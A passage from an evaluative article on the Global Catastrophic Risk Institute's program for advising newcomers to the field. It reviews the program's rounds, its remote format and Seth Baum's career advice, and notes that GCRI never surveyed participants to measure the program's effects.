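The 2020 round was unusually well suited to this because its narrow call attracted people interested in funded work that GCRI needed done. After working with more people in the broader 2021 round, GCRI expected the energy from its community work to carry over into the following year. However, the papers it planned with the 2021 participants don't appear in its publication lists.

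In 2022 GCRI worked with fewer people, and a smaller share of them came from the program. According to GCRI's annual report, two of that year's four Fellows had come through the program, one in the 2021 round and the other in 2022. GCRI named three Fellows in 2023, but only one was working with it on a research project, which was about the psychology of AI governance. The other two were collaborating from new organisations in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world.

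The program therefore seems to have helped GCRI's research most when it recruited for specific projects and could pay participants. GCRI hasn't compared the time its staff spent supervising participants with the work those participants produced. Supervising a student who needed a lot of guidance may well have taken more staff time than the student's work was worth. That would be fine for a training program, but it wouldn't support the claim that the program helped GCRI's research.

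### Working remotely

The pandemic tested the remote format when it began during the 2020 round, as organisers were cancelling conferences or postponing them indefinitely. GCRI wrote that it had adapted fairly easily because it had designed the program to run remotely and on a flexible schedule. It held one more one-on-one call than in 2019. The first round had included only one in-person meeting, so GCRI had little to change, which supports its explanation.

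GCRI accepted that remote contact isn't the same as meeting in person. Participants who talked to GCRI separately also had less chance to get to know each other. Baum has praised two fellowships, one on nuclear issues and one on biosecurity (which he took part in), for giving people a "shared cohort experience". GCRI's program mostly lacked this, although the group calls in 2019 and 2023 provided some of it.

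### Open entry and personal advice

GCRI called customised advice a core feature of the program. It reasoned that people can enter the field from almost any background, so no single course of study or set of entry requirements would suit them all. Baum pointed out that universities have no "pre-GCR" track comparable to pre-law or pre-med. He himself moved from engineering to a doctorate in geography and then a fellowship in environmental psychology.

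The variety of participants is consistent with this argument, but it doesn't show that open entry worked better than selection would have, because GCRI never ran a selective round to compare. A selective program could have given each participant more time, but it might have turned away people like Courtney Tee, who had no track record in the field. Personal advice also depends on who gives it. In January 2023, GCRI acknowledged that its team now consisted only of white men from very similar backgrounds, and said it was not happy about this. Introductions to people outside GCRI could partly make up for the team's narrow range of backgrounds.

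### Baum's common advice

By 2021 Baum was giving the same advice so often that he wrote it down. GCRI published it as *Common Points of Advice* for anyone who might find it useful, including people who had never joined the program. Baum warned readers that the advice came from his own experience and that they should seek advice from several people.

Much of the document is about how far to specialise. Baum recommended starting with one or a few strong specialisms, learning enough to work with people in other areas, and adding more over time. He thought generalists had an advantage in leadership and in jobs that combine unusual subjects, but that any piece of work still needs a focus.

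He thought the hardest and most important divide was the one between engineering and natural science on one side and social science, the humanities and policy on the other. One of his professors, John Kelmelis, was an expert in remote sensing when he joined the US State Department. Colleagues there kept asking him questions about other areas of science and technology because, as a scientist, he was often the most qualified person available.

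Baum also told newcomers to look for allies in neighbouring fields such as risk analysis, science and technology policy, and catastrophe insurance. For graduate study, he suggested interdisciplinary programs such as engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, but stressed that no single choice was best.

His main advice to graduate students was to finish their degrees, even though side projects on catastrophic risk can seem morally urgent, because he thought a degree would let them contribute more over a whole career. He recommended choosing a large subject for a thesis and then a small question within it. Someone interested in military AI, for example, could study how underwater drones affect anti-submarine warfare. He also urged students to ask practitioners what would be useful to them, and to consider managing research, which often lacks qualified people.

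Baum advised people to be formal at first when networking, since in his experience too little formality causes offence more often than too much. But he thought a clumsy message was almost always better than none. When an undergraduate asked him in December 2021 how to get involved, he said that networking is often what holds newcomers back and that the program existed largely to give them a way in. He added that they shouldn't restrict themselves to formal programs.

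The document is sensible and specific, although many of its examples are American and some of the advice would apply to any academic career. It also qualifies GCRI's case for personal advising, because staff can put advice that many people need on a web page with little effort and keep their calls for individual decisions and introductions. GCRI moved in this direction in 2022, when it asked newcomers to read the document first.

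### The program and GCRI's growth

GCRI also concluded in 2019 that the program had shown it could operate at a larger scale. If it raised the money to expand, it believed people it had met through the program were among those who could step in. This seemed right for two years, as the annual budget rose to about $400,000 in 2021 and the core team reached a peak of five. GCRI hoped to run the next round on an even larger scale.

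The 2022 round was smaller instead. By the end of that year the budget was down to about $350,000, and GCRI was not looking for money to expand its team. It was considering doing more public outreach, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had convinced it that too few experts were explaining catastrophic risk to the public. It expected to keep supporting newcomers, through new rounds of the program "or in some other format". That phrase is the clearest sign that GCRI was reconsidering the program, but it did not criticize how the program had worked and kept much the same format in 2023.

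Two years later Baum was the only member of the core team. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he wrote that GCRI had considered disbanding. He blamed its small size partly on an environment that favoured work on single risks over GCRI's work across all of them, but he took full responsibility and said there was a lot GCRI could have done differently. He didn't connect any of this to the program, which he said had gone well that year.

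The busy program turned out to be a poor test of whether GCRI could grow. A small staff could manage many short conversations, but keeping a larger team also takes steady funding and people who stay. Advising took little time, which helps explain how the program outlasted most of the team. On the assumptions used for 2019 and 2021, the 2024 round needed about 46 hours, which one person could fit in around other work.

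The program may also have continued after 2024. In a biography from about 2026, Baum described it as annual and wrote that it had supported over 300 people in seven years, which suggests a seventh round in 2025. But the highest figures GCRI has given for the first six rounds already add up to just over 300, so the program could have reached that total without a seventh.

### Outside judgements and what GCRI did not measure

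Funders provide some evidence from outside GCRI. Gordon Irlam's repeated support suggests that he was satisfied, though he was also paying for research on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page, but that money was for the whole organisation and so is weak evidence of what the fund thought of the program. Anyone trying to judge the program would have had little to compare it with. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) noted in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that the field had grown considerably over two decades but had itself been little studied.

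Other organisations have reported on similar work in much the same way as GCRI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale, also advises people who want to join its field. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) mentions calls or meetings with over 150 people and very positive feedback on its community programs.

A small mentoring program for science students collected better evidence. It placed 34 students with academic labs, and the students joined lab meetings remotely during the 2020–21 academic year. Lotterhos (2021) reported that the organisers then surveyed students and mentors anonymously to assess the program's impact and find out whether it had made their network more diverse. Thirty-three of the 34 students replied.

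GCRI's summaries from 2020 to 2023 include no survey of this kind. GCRI would probably have had a lower response rate, since many of its participants had only one call, but even a partial survey could have reached people who found the advice useless. It could have asked participants whether their plans had changed, whether they had stayed in touch with the people they were introduced to, and where else they would have gone for advice. GCRI would have had to ask again at least a year later to learn about slower effects on careers, such as Tee's new job.
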